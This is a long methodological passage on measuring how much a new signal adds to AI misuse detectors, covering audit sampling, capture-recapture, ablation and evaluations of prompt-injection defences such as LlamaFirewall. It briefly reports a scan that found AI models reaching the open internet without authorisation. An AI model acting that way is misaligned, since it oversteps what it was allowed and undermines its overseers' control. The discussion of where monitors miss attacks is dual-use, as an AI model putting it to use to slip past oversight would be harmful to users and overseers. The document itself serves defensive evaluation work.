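Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the bottom stratum. In 97% of audits, reviewers would find no attacks there and the estimate would average 90. In most of the others they would find one, and the estimate would rise by 385. A single mistaken label would have the same effect. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of software that looks for mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports, drew more reports from one of its strata to try to avoid this problem. By the study's calculation, with only fifteen draws from that stratum, one mislabelled report would have a weight above 300 and would dominate the estimated false-positive rate.

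Stratifying may still yield too few attacks. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a check on an AI scanner that looks for problems in tests of AI agents. The researchers aimed to read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark, but they struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed problems, and their estimates of the scanner's recall had wide confidence intervals.

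Operators can also stratify conversations by whether both detectors, one or neither flagged them, and estimate the number of attacks in each group. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the Begg and Greenes correction in this way to three screening tests for prostate cancer. The "neither" group is the hardest to estimate because it contains 998,640 conversations in case B.

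### Rechecking only the disagreements

Medical researchers use the term discrepant analysis for a method that saves effort by assuming two tests are right when they agree and investigating only the cases where they differ. *A 30-Min Nucleic Acid Amplification Point-of-Care Test for Genital Chlamydia trachomatis Infection* compared a new test with the one clinics already used. The researchers accepted the result as true when the two tests agreed, and otherwise ran a third test and went with the majority. They cited limits on money and time as the reason.

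The method favours the new test because rechecking can raise its score but never lower it. Each disagreement with the old test first counts as an error by the new one, and the recheck either confirms that error or removes it. When both tests make the same mistake, nobody rechecks the case, so the new test's wrong result still counts as correct.

A coin toss illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose the operator treats the primary detector's flags as the truth and tests a coin that flags half of all conversations at random. The coin flags 950 of the 1,900 conversations that the primary detector flags, so its recall appears to be 50%, which is correct. Reviewers then settle every disagreement between the coin and the detector without error.

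| Flagged by | Attacks | Benign conversations | Counted as attacks after the recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 450 | 500 | 950 |
| Primary detector only | 450 | 500 | 450 |
| Coin only | 50 | 499,500 | 50 |
| Neither | 50 | 499,500 | 0 |

The total is now 1,450 supposed attacks, of which the coin flagged 1,000, a recall of 69%. The reviewers cleared the 500 benign conversations that only the primary detector had flagged, but not the 500 that the coin had also flagged. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of research methods, notes that experts typically advise against discrepant analysis because its estimates are biased.

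Developers can easily do the same thing with a misuse detector. They look through a new signal's false alarms and correct the labels of those that were real attacks. Each correction is right, but they all favour the new signal, while mislabelled attacks that it also missed remain labelled benign. To avoid this bias, reviewers should also recheck a random sample of the cases where the signal and the label agree, and weight it as in a stratified audit. Another option is to leave the accuracy figures unchanged. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* investigated the discrepancies and reported the findings, but did not use them to recalculate the test's performance.

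### Estimating the total from the overlap

Biologists count fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. This method is called capture-recapture. If the second catch is a fair sample of all the fish, the marked share of that catch equals the marked share of the lake. With two detectors and reviewers to confirm the attacks each one flags,

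estimated total = attacks caught by the first × attacks caught by the second / attacks caught by both

In case B, the estimate is 900 × 600 / 540 = 1,000 attacks, which is correct. The detectors caught 960 different attacks between them, so both missed 40. In case A, the estimate is 900 × 600 / 590, or about 915. The detectors caught 910 between them, so the estimate implies that both missed only about 5 attacks, when the true number is 90.

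The formula assumes that the new signal catches the same share of the attacks the primary detector misses as of those it catches. But the operator is trying to find out whether that is true. In case A the signal caught 590 of the 900 attacks that the primary detector caught, so the formula gives a conditional recall of 66%. In case B it gives 60%. The true figures are 10% in case A and 60% in case B, so capture-recapture ranks the two signals in the wrong order.

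Capture-recapture will usually underestimate the number of attacks if both detectors find the same ones difficult. In the earlier example based on Eckhardt and Lee's model, both detectors miss 68 of 1,000 attacks, but the method would estimate that they both miss about 1. It overestimates the total if the signal is especially good at catching attacks the primary detector misses. If the primary detector had missed 90 of the signal's 600 catches, the estimate would be 1,059 attacks, which is 59 too many.

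Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture on a problem where the true count was known. The aim was to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from every record. The records were two kinds of activity log and the final state of the system the agents had worked on. Theodoro repeatedly shut down both logs' forwarding programs at once, so the logs lost entries at the same times. When the estimate compared the final state with the two logs combined, its 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of problems with the data, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate to just under 90%. When the estimate used the two logs alone, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs.

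Two classifiers that read the same text probably resemble the two logs. Reports from victims or the police might be more like the final state because they reach the operator by a different route, but they would cover only the attacks that caused noticeable harm. Even with a good second source, the estimated count can be wrong. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The share of intervals containing the true count fell from about 95% to 19%, but the intervals were hardly any wider, so an analyst could not have seen the problem from the results.

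A more honest use of the overlap is to try a range of assumptions. Let the odds ratio describe how strongly catches by the two detectors go together among attacks, with 1 meaning that they are unrelated. Then

missed by both = odds ratio × (caught only by the first × caught only by the second) / caught by both

If the operator thinks the odds ratio is between 1 and 20, the estimated number of attacks missed by both detectors is between 5 and 105 in case A, and between 40 and 800 in case B. The true odds ratio in case A is about 17. The ranges for missed attacks are too wide to give a useful figure for conditional recall, but they show how much the estimate depends on an assumption that the operator can't test using the flagged conversations.

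### Labels from a stronger classifier

An operator could have a more capable AI model label a large body of traffic and use those labels as the reference, instead of estimating the number of misses. This is far cheaper than using human readers. But any attack that the labelling model misses counts as benign, so if the new signal catches it, the catch counts as a false alarm.

Suppose that in case B the labelling model correctly labels 50 of the primary detector's 100 misses as attacks. These include all 25 that a lower threshold would catch, but only 20 of the 60 that the new signal catches. The signal's conditional recall then appears to be 20 out of 50, or 40%. It also seems to raise 440 extra false alarms instead of 400, because the other 40 attacks it catches are counted as false alarms. The signal therefore appears to raise 22 false alarms for each extra attack it catches, compared with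 16 for the lower threshold, so the operator would reject it even though it really catches 35 more attacks. This could happen if the labelling model and the primary detector used the same text and the signal used account history.

Mislabelling benign conversations can distort the estimate even more, because there are so many benign conversations. If the labelling model recognised all 100 missed attacks but wrongly labelled 0.1% of the unflagged benign conversations as attacks, it would add 999 false attacks to the count. If the signal's errors were unrelated to the labelling model's, the signal would flag hardly any of these, and its measured conditional recall would drop from 60% to about 5%.

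An operator who knows how often the labelling model is wrong can, in principle, correct for its errors, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* lists several ways to do this for medical tests. When attacks are rare, however, the operator has to know the error rate very precisely. The labelling model in this example labels 1,099 of the unflagged conversations as attacks. An operator who believed that its false-positive rate was 0.09% instead of 0.1% would conclude that there were 200 misses, twice the real number. To measure the rate with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, people would have to label about 100,000 benign conversations.

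It is much easier to have people read the 1,099 conversations that the model labels as attacks. This removes the false positives, but the attacks that the model missed remain uncounted.

### When no label is certain

Bayesian methods treat the truth about each case as unknown and estimate it along with the accuracy of the tests. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* (Ling, Pai and colleagues, 2014) develops such a method for latent tuberculosis, a symptomless infection that no test can identify with certainty, to estimate how much a newer blood test adds to the traditional skin test.

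Their model contains five unknowns, namely how common the infection is, and the recall and false-positive rate of each test. For each combination of results, it adds up the infected and uninfected people who would produce it. If π is the share of people infected, R1 and R2 are the recalls, and F1 and F2 are the false-positive rates, then

P(both tests positive) = π × R1 × R2 + (1 − π) × F1 × F2

and the other three combinations have similar formulas. The four probabilities must add up to 1, so the data supply only three independent numbers for five unknowns. Researchers have to provide the rest as prior distributions, which express what they already believe about at least two of the unknowns and how sure they are.

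This equation also assumes that the tests' errors are unrelated. Allowing for related errors adds two unknowns, one for infected people and one for uninfected people. The researchers then need prior information on at least four unknowns. Ling and colleagues found that related errors reduce the value of the new test. Their estimates could be imprecise even under favourable conditions. In a simulated group of 1,000 people, 30% infected, the new test had an IDI of 0.24, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.51.

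The priors also have to suit the population. Ling and colleagues took the skin test's false-positive rate to be 1–4% for health workers in India but 35–45% in Portugal, where many had been vaccinated after infancy, which makes the test less reliable. Similarly, a misuse detector's recall in red-teaming may be a poor guide to its recall on real traffic. Operators are least likely to have evidence for the prior that matters most, which is how strongly the two detectors' misses are correlated. The main advantage of the Bayesian approach is that it makes operators state these beliefs and shows how much the answer changes when the beliefs change, but it can't replace reading conversations that neither detector flagged.

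### Anthropic's search of contractor chats

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a large gap in the company's monitoring and a search for any attacks that had gone through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of suspicious traffic, so any attack in those chats was missed and left unrecorded.

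Reading a random sample was impractical because, by the earlier rule, ruling out even 100 harmful exchanges would have required reading about 4 million exchanges. Anthropic instead had its model Claude Sonnet 5 examine everything the contractors had typed and flag harmful biological content.

| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 | – |
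| From deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| All others | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

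The search is good evidence that the chats contained little misuse that Claude Sonnet 5 would rate as high risk. But the model flagged every transcript in the table, and as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved, labels from flagged transcripts can't put a limit on how much misuse it missed. A stratified sample of the unflagged transcripts, weighted towards those it rated slightly suspicious, would have helped to check for missed misuse.

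The red-teaming transcripts are a weaker point. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have been hired by one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's harmful requests would have looked like part of the job. If the 30 transcripts that staff read were a random sample of the 378, and none were harmful, the other 348 could still include up to about 34 harmful ones, at 95% confidence.

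Anthropic later ran a larger search for harmful actions by its own models during tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) reports that a first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, for closer examination. The company identified four incidents in which models had reached the open internet without authorisation. It disclosed three on 30 July and found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August.

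## Which ablation designs isolate what the new signal contributes?

An ablation measures what one component contributes by comparing a system with and without it. Most operators run several detectors at once, so each detector's measured contribution depends on which others are running during the test.

Suppose a primary detector catches 900 of 1,000 attacks, and the operator is considering adding an activation probe, a second text classifier, or both. The operator tests the primary detector alone, with each addition separately, and with both, setting the thresholds each time so that the system raises 1,000 false alarms.

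| Arrangement | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Primary detector alone | 900 |
| With the probe | 950 |
| With the text classifier | 950 |
| With both | 955 |

In an add-one-in design, the experimenter adds each signal to the primary detector by itself. In an example with two signals, each catches 50 more attacks, which suggests a total of 100, but together they catch only 55 more. In a leave-one-out design, the experimenter removes one signal at a time from the complete system. In the same example, removing either signal loses 5 attacks, which suggests a total of 10. Both totals are wrong because the signals mostly catch the same attacks, and whichever signal is added first gets the credit for those, as in a hierarchical regression.

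A full factorial design tests every combination of signals. With two signals, that takes only one more run than either of the simpler designs, but the number of combinations doubles with each added signal, reaching 32 with five. The factorial design also measures the interaction between the signals, which here is 955 − 950 − 950 + 900, or −45. The interaction would be zero if the signals' gains added up.

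People who want a single figure for each signal often use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and averages a signal's gain over every order in which the signals could be added. For two signals,

Shapley value of the probe = ½ × (gain when added first) + ½ × (gain when added last)

This gives ½ × 50 + ½ × 5 = 27.5 attacks for the probe and the same for the text classifier. The two values add up to 55, the true joint gain.

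### Matching the figure to the decision

| Decision | Comparison | Attacks gained or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt one signal when neither is in use | 950 − 900 | 50 |
| Adopt the other one as well | 955 − 950 | 5 |
| Retire one signal when both are in use | 955 − 950 | 5 |
| Retire both | 955 − 900 | 55 |

The Shapley value is not an answer to any of these questions. Suppose each signal must catch at least 20 more attacks to justify its cost. Running one signal is the right choice because it leaves a surplus of 30 attacks, while running both leaves only 15. An operator who compared each signal's Shapley value of 27.5 with the threshold of 20 would keep both. One who looked only at the leave-one-out results would retire both and lose 55 attacks, instead of the 10 those results suggest. Retiring one signal and then repeating the test would avoid that mistake.

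*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) points out that leave-one-out gives a value of zero to each of two components that do the same essential job. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves that the Shapley value still gives each of two identical signals half the credit. That split would mislead an operator deciding whether to pay for the second signal, which adds nothing to the first, although it may be a fair way to divide a bonus between the teams that built them.

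Order effects of this size occur in real systems. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested layered defences for a system that answers questions from a collection of documents, some of which an attacker had altered. The layer that filters retrieved passages improved the results by 0.435 on its own, but by only 0.148 when a later layer also checked the answers. The filter was removing the same poisoned passages that the later layer would have rejected.

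A layer that adds nothing while another defence is working may still be worth keeping as a backup in case that defence sometimes fails. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter on the model's output prevented every leak of secret information in 15,000 attacks, so no other defence could have improved on it. Without the filter, a combination of the other defences let some leaks through, but none with a severity above 0.10, while each of those defences alone allowed leaks rated 0.9 or higher.

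### Retraining after each removal

Statisticians have a formal version of leave-one-out called leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO, where a covariate is any input to a prediction. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2018), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, split the data in half and fit the model twice on the first half, once with the covariate and once without it. On each case in the second half, they calculate

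excess error = |outcome − prediction without the covariate| − |outcome − prediction with it|

If the average or median excess error is clearly above zero, the covariate improves prediction. An experimenter who tests several covariates should demand stronger evidence for each, because one may appear useful by chance.

Lei and colleagues tried leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) on simulated data with 200 cases and 500 covariates, of which only five affected the outcome. The fitted model used those five and 12 irrelevant ones. The LOCO intervals were well above zero for the five real covariates and close to zero for the other 12. A trained detector may therefore give weight to a signal that doesn't help, so the weight is poor evidence of the signal's value.

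Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define importance without reference to any particular model:

importance = performance of the best possible predictor with the signal − performance of the best possible predictor without it

The experimenter estimates each part by training a separate model for it as well as possible. Performance can mean R², AUC or accuracy. The same definition works for a group of signals, so it can show that the probe and the text classifier are valuable together even if each is nearly redundant. Accuracy would be a bad choice for misuse detection. In the running example, the primary detector makes 1,100 errors (100 misses and 1,000 false alarms), but one that never flagged anything would make only 1,000. The number of attacks caught within the false-positive budget is a better measure.

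This definition can't produce a negative value, because an ideal predictor could always ignore a useless signal. An operator's actual system can get worse when a signal is added, so the operator should measure that system. To make the comparison fair, the operator has to retrain the version without the signal and reset its threshold.

Setting a signal's score to zero without refitting the ensemble can exaggerate what that signal contributes. Cunningham and colleagues used an ensemble with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the text classifier. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5. With the probe's score set to zero, the combined score can't exceed 0.45, so the system never flags anything and the probe appears to be responsible for every attack the ensemble catches. Refitting the weights and threshold would show how many attacks the text classifier can catch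 by itself.

The error is smaller, but easier to overlook, when the operator flags whatever either detector flags. In case B, switching off the signal appears to lose 60 attacks, but the real loss is 35, because lowering the primary detector's threshold until false alarms return to their previous number recovers the other 25. Retraining matters for a similar reason, since a text classifier trained alongside a probe may have learned little about the attacks the probe already caught, and could learn to catch some of them if retrained without it.

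Even "switching off" a stage can mean several things in a cascade, where a later stage decides only the cases that earlier stages send to it. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) examined a gateway that protects AI agents against instructions hidden in the data they read. Deleting one stage changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on how the experimenter defined its removal. The study recommends also replacing the stage with a constant answer, which tests whether its decisions matter while keeping the rest of the route intact. They mattered little in this gateway, where even a much stronger classifier in the same position barely changed the system's output. Evaluations of 16 of the 19 layered defences in the study's sample relied on removing or isolating components.

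The one good reason to remove a signal without retraining anything is to learn what would happen during an outage of that signal, when the system would be running unadjusted.

### Controls for other explanations

A fair ablation can show that a system catches more attacks with the new signal, but the gain may have little to do with the evidence the signal draws on. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complain that researchers often propose several changes at once and don't test which of them produced the improvement. They cite Melis and colleagues, who found that a series of gains in language modeling credited to new network designs had come from better tuning of the training settings. With equally careful tuning, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best.

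The same thing could easily happen with a misuse detector. A team that builds a new signal usually collects new examples, trains another model and spends weeks adjusting it, while leaving the primary detector unchanged. Three controls, shown here with invented results at 1,000 false alarms, separate these effects.

| Arrangement | Attacks caught | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Primary detector as it stands | 900 | – |
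| Plus a shuffled version of the signal | 899 | The fitting or testing procedure creates a gain by itself |
| Plus a retrained copy of the primary detector | 920 | Any second noisy score would help |
| Primary detector with the signal's extra data and compute | 925 | The gain comes from more data, computing or tuning |
| Both of the last two changes together | 935 | The two explanations jointly account for the gain |
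| Plus the new signal | 950 | – |

To make the shuffled version, the experimenter randomly reassigns the signal's scores among the conversations and refits the system. The scores keep their distribution but, as *High-Dimensional Inference Based on the Leave-One-Covariate-Out LASSO Path* (2020) explains for covariates in general, lose their connection with the outcome. A gain from the shuffled signal would point to a fault in the experiment, such as choosing the threshold on the test data or letting false alarms exceed the budget.

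Shuffling the new signal's scores separately among attacks and among benign conversations preserves its standalone recall and false-positive rate but removes any tendency to miss the same attacks as the primary detector. In case A, the shuffled signal would catch about 60 of the primary detector's misses instead of 10. The difference of about 50 is the number of catches lost to shared blind spots.

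The second-copy control shows how much of the gain comes from averaging out noise, provided the experimenter adds the copy to the system in the same way as the new signal. One copy may be unusually good or bad, so it is better to train several and report the range. For example, if five copies caught between 905 and 940 attacks, a lead of 15 over their average would be unconvincing evidence for the new signal.

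The third control gives the primary detector any other resources the signal's developers used, including labelled examples, training time and attempts at tuning. It also allows the primary detector the same amount of computing during use. If the new signal doubles the computing for each conversation, one comparison is with a primary detector twice as large.

In the table, the last two controls catch 20 and 25 more attacks separately but only 35 more together, because they catch some of the same attacks, as signals do. Subtracting both separate gains from the new signal's 50 would leave 5, but the new signal leads the best alternative, the two controls together, by 15. The operator can credit those 15 attacks to the new kind of evidence.

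Lipton and Steinhardt warn that ablation is "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method", and they recommend examining individual errors too. A developer would read the 15 or so attacks that only the new signal caught. If the signal uses account history, that history plausibly explains the catches when most of the attacks look harmless without the earlier conversations. Another explanation is more likely if they look like attacks the primary detector usually catches.

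### LlamaFirewall's two layers

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of defences that Meta uses for its AI agents. One layer, PromptGuard 2, is a small classifier that looks for malicious instructions in incoming text. Another, AlignmentCheck, uses a large language model to check whether the agent's reasoning and actions still serve the user's goal. The researchers tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks while reading data that contains planted instructions. The attacker is a third party rather than the user, but the design is a complete two-by-two factorial, with results for neither layer, each layer alone, and both together.

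| Layers in use | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

PromptGuard 2 cuts attack success by 10.1 percentage points when added first and by about 1.2 when added last. AlignmentCheck cuts it by 14.7 points when added first and about 5.8 when added last. Adding PromptGuard 2 to AlignmentCheck is therefore a modest improvement, though it reduces task completion by only 0.4 points and needs little computing. Adding AlignmentCheck to PromptGuard 2 prevents more attacks but reduces task completion by 4.3 points.

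If layers fail independently, an attack's chance of getting through all of them is the product of their miss rates, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains for layered defences in general. PromptGuard 2 alone lets through 7.5/17.6, or 43%, of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and AlignmentCheck alone lets through 2.9/17.6, or 16%. If they failed independently, together they would let through about 7%, for an attack success rate of 1.2%. The actual rate was 1.75%, roughly 40% higher. PromptGuard 2 stops 57% of all attacks that would otherwise succeed but only about 40% of those that AlignmentCheck misses, so attacks missed by one layer are more likely to be missed by the other. This correlation is fairly mild, perhaps because one layer examines the incoming text and the other examines the agent's behaviour.

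The arrangements in this comparison harm ordinary use by different amounts, since each completes a different share of tasks. In a separate comparison on AgentDojo, reported in DeepLearning.AI's *Cybersecurity for Agents*, PromptGuard 2 alone reduced attack success to 3.3%, presumably with a stricter threshold. Against that result, the advantage of using both layers falls from 5.8 points to about 1.6. A fair test would tighten PromptGuard 2 until it also completed only 42.7% of tasks.

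LlamaFirewall's layers hardly interfere with each other on harmless tasks. Together they reduce task completion by 5.0 points, close to the 5.3-point sum of their separate reductions. Other combinations interfere more. In a system with four defences, *DefenseComposer* (2026) traced 30 of the 38 failures it examined on harmless tasks to interactions between the defences. For example, one defence might reword a request and remove wording that another needed. Testing each defence alone would not have revealed those failures.

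Factorial results also depend on the model that the defences protect. In simulated control rooms run by AI agents, *NRT-Bench* (2026) found that the same set of guardrails lowered attack success by 16.7 points when the agents used GPT-5.4 mini but raised it by 9.8 points when they used Claude Haiku 4.5. The study suggests this is because Haiku more often expressed harmful actions in loose prose that the guardrails didn't recognise. An operator should therefore repeat the ablation after changing the underlying model.

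### Ablation on live traffic

In a shadow deployment, the new signal scores real conversations, and the system logs the results without acting on them. The operator can measure how often the signal flags ordinary traffic, how much its flags overlap with the primary detector's, and how much compute it needs under a realistic load. Reviewers can then read the conversations that only the new signal flagged and count the attacks. If several signals run in shadow at once, the operator can use the same logs to evaluate every combination of them in a factorial design.

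A shadow deployment has the large advantage of covering millions of conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used a random sample of 5,000 real conversations to measure how often its classifiers caused additional refusals. The increase was 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag only about five of 5,000, which is too few to compare two designs. A shadow deployment also lets the operator compare detectors on identical traffic. Cunningham and colleagues later compared four systems using refusal rates from the first week after deployment, so if the systems went live at different times, changes in what users asked could explain part of the difference.

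Shadow deployment can't show what would happen if the new signal acted. A user whose request is blocked might give up, rephrase it, complain or leave for another company. The primary detector also keeps acting during the test, so the records can't show how well the new signal would work as a replacement. If the detector stops a conversation at the third message, there is no fourth message for the new signal to score.

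To measure the effects of acting on the signal, the operator can divide accounts into two groups at random, much as the DENSE trial randomly chose which women to offer MRI. The operator then acts on the signal in one group and only records it in the other. Assigning whole accounts works better than assigning conversations, because someone blocked in one conversation may try again in the next. If the groups later differ in appeals, repeated attempts or reported harm, acting on the signal is probably the cause. People with several accounts can still end up in both groups, which makes the result less clear.

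Rare harms require very large trials. Suppose that, as in case B, 100 attacks per million conversations get past the primary detector and 40 get past the combination, and that one in 20 of these leads to harm that the operator eventually hears about. The operator would be comparing five known incidents per million conversations with two. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the operator would need about 6 million conversations in each group. During the trial, about 360 attacks that the signal would have stopped would get through in the group without it.

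An operator might reasonably accept that for spam, but accepting it for help with a biological weapon would be indefensible if the operator already had good evidence that the signal worked. Medical researchers face the same limit, and generally leave a control group untreated only while experts are unsure whether the treatment is better. A leave-one-out trial is harder to justify than an add-one-in trial because it removes a working safeguard. Shadow deployment doesn't remove the problem, since staff who find a dangerous conversation in the records can't ignore it for the sake of the experiment.

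Operators can still randomise when they are unsure which option is better. They could compare two promising signals, or test whether immediate blocking works better than rapid human review. If a signal can't go live everywhere at once, they could choose at random which accounts get it first, and end the comparison as soon as everyone can have it. For the most dangerous misuse, they can replay recorded conversations through each setup, or randomly assign red-teamers to different defences in a test environment.

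## Why do gains measured on known misses shrink on new attacks?

Developers can run ablations only on attacks they already know about. They usually know of few attacks that the primary detector misses, and many of those resemble one another. Developers have often studied these same attacks while designing the new signal, which tends to make its gain look larger than it will be on new attacks.

### Twenty misses

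Suppose the primary detector catches 95% of 400 test attacks, leaving 20 misses, and a new signal flags 10 of them. Its conditional recall is 50%, but even if the misses are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from 27% to 73%. Adding the signal could therefore raise overall recall by 1.4 to 3.6 percentage points.

The developer would need about 80 misses to halve the width of that interval. Finding them would take 1,600 test attacks, or 8,000 if the primary detector caught 99% of attacks.

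### Misses from the same family

Attacks in one family tend to be caught or missed together, so the second miss from a family adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians adjust for this with

effective number of misses = number of misses / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of misses in each family and ρ is the correlation within a family. If ρ is 0, the signal's success on one attack has no bearing on the next attack in the same family. If ρ is 1, the signal catches all of a family or none of it.

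With 100 misses in five families of 20 and a correlation of 0.5, the denominator is 10.5, so the 100 misses carry about as much information as 10 independent ones. In case B of the running example, the signal flags 60 of 100 misses. The interval for its conditional recall is 50% to 70% if the misses are independent, but roughly 29% to 91% with this clustering. Even the wider interval is probably too narrow, because five families are too few to measure how much families differ.

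Collecting more examples of the same attacks hardly helps. With 40 misses from each of the five families instead of 20, the effective number of misses rises only from 9.5 to 9.8. Adding five new families with 20 misses each would instead double it from 9.5 to 19.

The correlation between a detector's results on prompts from the same attack family can be close to 1. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors that read the internal states of four small open models, using twelve attack families. In one family, all 500 prompts made the same request with different additions. On the model Llama 2, one detector flagged 11% of them at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. For such a detector, the 500 prompts provide barely more information than one. Tehabsim and colleagues note that their intervals, which they calculated by resampling, don't measure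 how well a detector generalises to unseen attack strategies. A developer can get a more realistic interval by resampling whole families instead of single prompts, and should also report the result for each family.

### The best of fifty signals

Teams usually test several signals. They may try probes on different layers of the model, different training methods and different ways of summarising an account's history, then report whichever works best.

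Suppose a team tries 50 candidate signals on the 20 misses, and each would catch 10% of misses in the long run. Any one candidate has a 4.3% chance of catching five or more of the 20. But if the candidates' results are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.957⁵⁰, or about 89%. On average, the winner will appear to catch 27% of misses, but its catch rate on new attacks will be 10%. If the team chose the winner using 200 misses instead, it would appear to catch only about 15%. The overestimate is also smaller when candidates closely resemble one another, because they amount to fewer than 50 separate attempts.

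To keep the risk of a false discovery across all 50 candidates below 5%, the team would have to require the winner to catch at least 8 of the 20 misses. A signal that truly caught 40% of misses would fail that test about four times in ten. If the team can find fresh misses, testing the winner once on those is a better option.

Geneticists learned about this problem when they began to diagnose cancer from the activity of thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, re-examined measurements of 2,000 genes in 62 colon tissue samples. Other researchers had reported diagnostic rules that used only a few genes and made almost no errors. But they had chosen the genes using all the samples before testing the rules by cross-validation, which means repeatedly setting aside part of the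 data, fitting the rule to the rest and testing it on the part set aside.

A rule with three genes had an error rate of 6.5% when tested that way. When Ambroise and McLachlan chose the genes afresh in every round, without using the samples set aside, the error rate was about 15% for rules with eight or so genes. They then shuffled the labels so that no gene could predict them. The faulty procedure still produced rules with an error rate close to zero, while the corrected one gave 40% to 45%, about the same as guessing.

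Tuning a classifier's settings can also make it look more accurate than it is, even without selecting genes. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, simulated groups of 40 patients with no difference between the healthy and the sick. They tried many settings of a standard classifier and kept the one with the lowest cross-validated error. That error was below 30% in 38% of the simulations, although the classifiers did no better than chance on new patients. A developer who chooses an ensemble's weights based on their test set results introduces the same bias.

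### Attacks that aren't attacks

Some conversations labelled as attacks are actually benign. The primary detector will usually, and correctly, leave these unflagged, but they then count as misses. Suppose 1% of 10,000 conversations labelled as attacks are benign, and the primary detector flags none of those 100.

| Primary detector's recall on real attacks | Real misses | Mislabelled "misses" | Share of apparent misses that are benign |
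|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 990 | 100 | 9% |
| 98% | 198 | 100 | 34% |
| 99.5% | 50 | 100 | 67% |

A label error rate that hardly affects the primary detector's recall can therefore dominate the test of a signal added to it, and the problem gets worse as the primary detector improves. The shares would be lower if the primary detector flagged some of the benign conversations. If it flagged half, the share in the middle row would be 20%.

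Label errors can make a signal look worse or better than it is. In the middle row, a signal that catches 60% of the real misses and flags none of the benign conversations will appear to catch only 40%. A second signal might have learned to flag the kind of harmless conversation that the labellers mistook for attacks. If it flags 90 of those 100 conversations and no real misses, its conditional recall will appear to be 30%. In use, it would catch no extra attacks and would raise false alarms on harmless conversations of that kind.

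One per cent may be optimistic, because people and models disagree about what counts as misuse. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 model replies that an automated judge had labelled harmful, and only 3 met their stricter standard, which required harm that someone could act on.

Reading the 298 apparent misses in the middle row would take a few days at most and would remove most of the problem. Reviewers should again work without seeing either detector's score, and they should not dismiss cases just because they are hard. In the colon data, deleting the six samples with doubtful labels removed almost all of the selection bias. This did not reassure Ambroise and McLachlan, because any rule will have an error rate near zero once researchers delete every case that is hard to classify.

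### Training on the mistakes

A natural way to build a complementary signal is to train it on the primary detector's errors. Boosting, a machine learning method, applies the same idea by training a series of simple classifiers, each focused on the cases the earlier ones got wrong, and combining them in a weighted vote.

AdaBoost, the best-known version, gives each case a weight of e^(−margin), where the margin measures how strongly the vote so far supports the case's label. Suppose the vote is right about every case, with a strength of 3, but 1% of the labels are wrong. Each correctly labelled case has a margin of 3 and a weight of e^(−3), or about 0.05. Each mislabelled case has a margin of −3, because the vote contradicts its label, and a weight of e³, or about 20. The mislabelled 1% carries 80% of the total weight, so the next classifier will mostly learn to reproduce the labelling errors.

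Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, studied a broad class of boosting methods that includes AdaBoost. They proved that for any method in the class, and any rate of random label errors above zero, there is a simple dataset that the method learns well from correct labels but classifies no better than a coin toss once the errors are present. Stopping training early doesn't prevent this.

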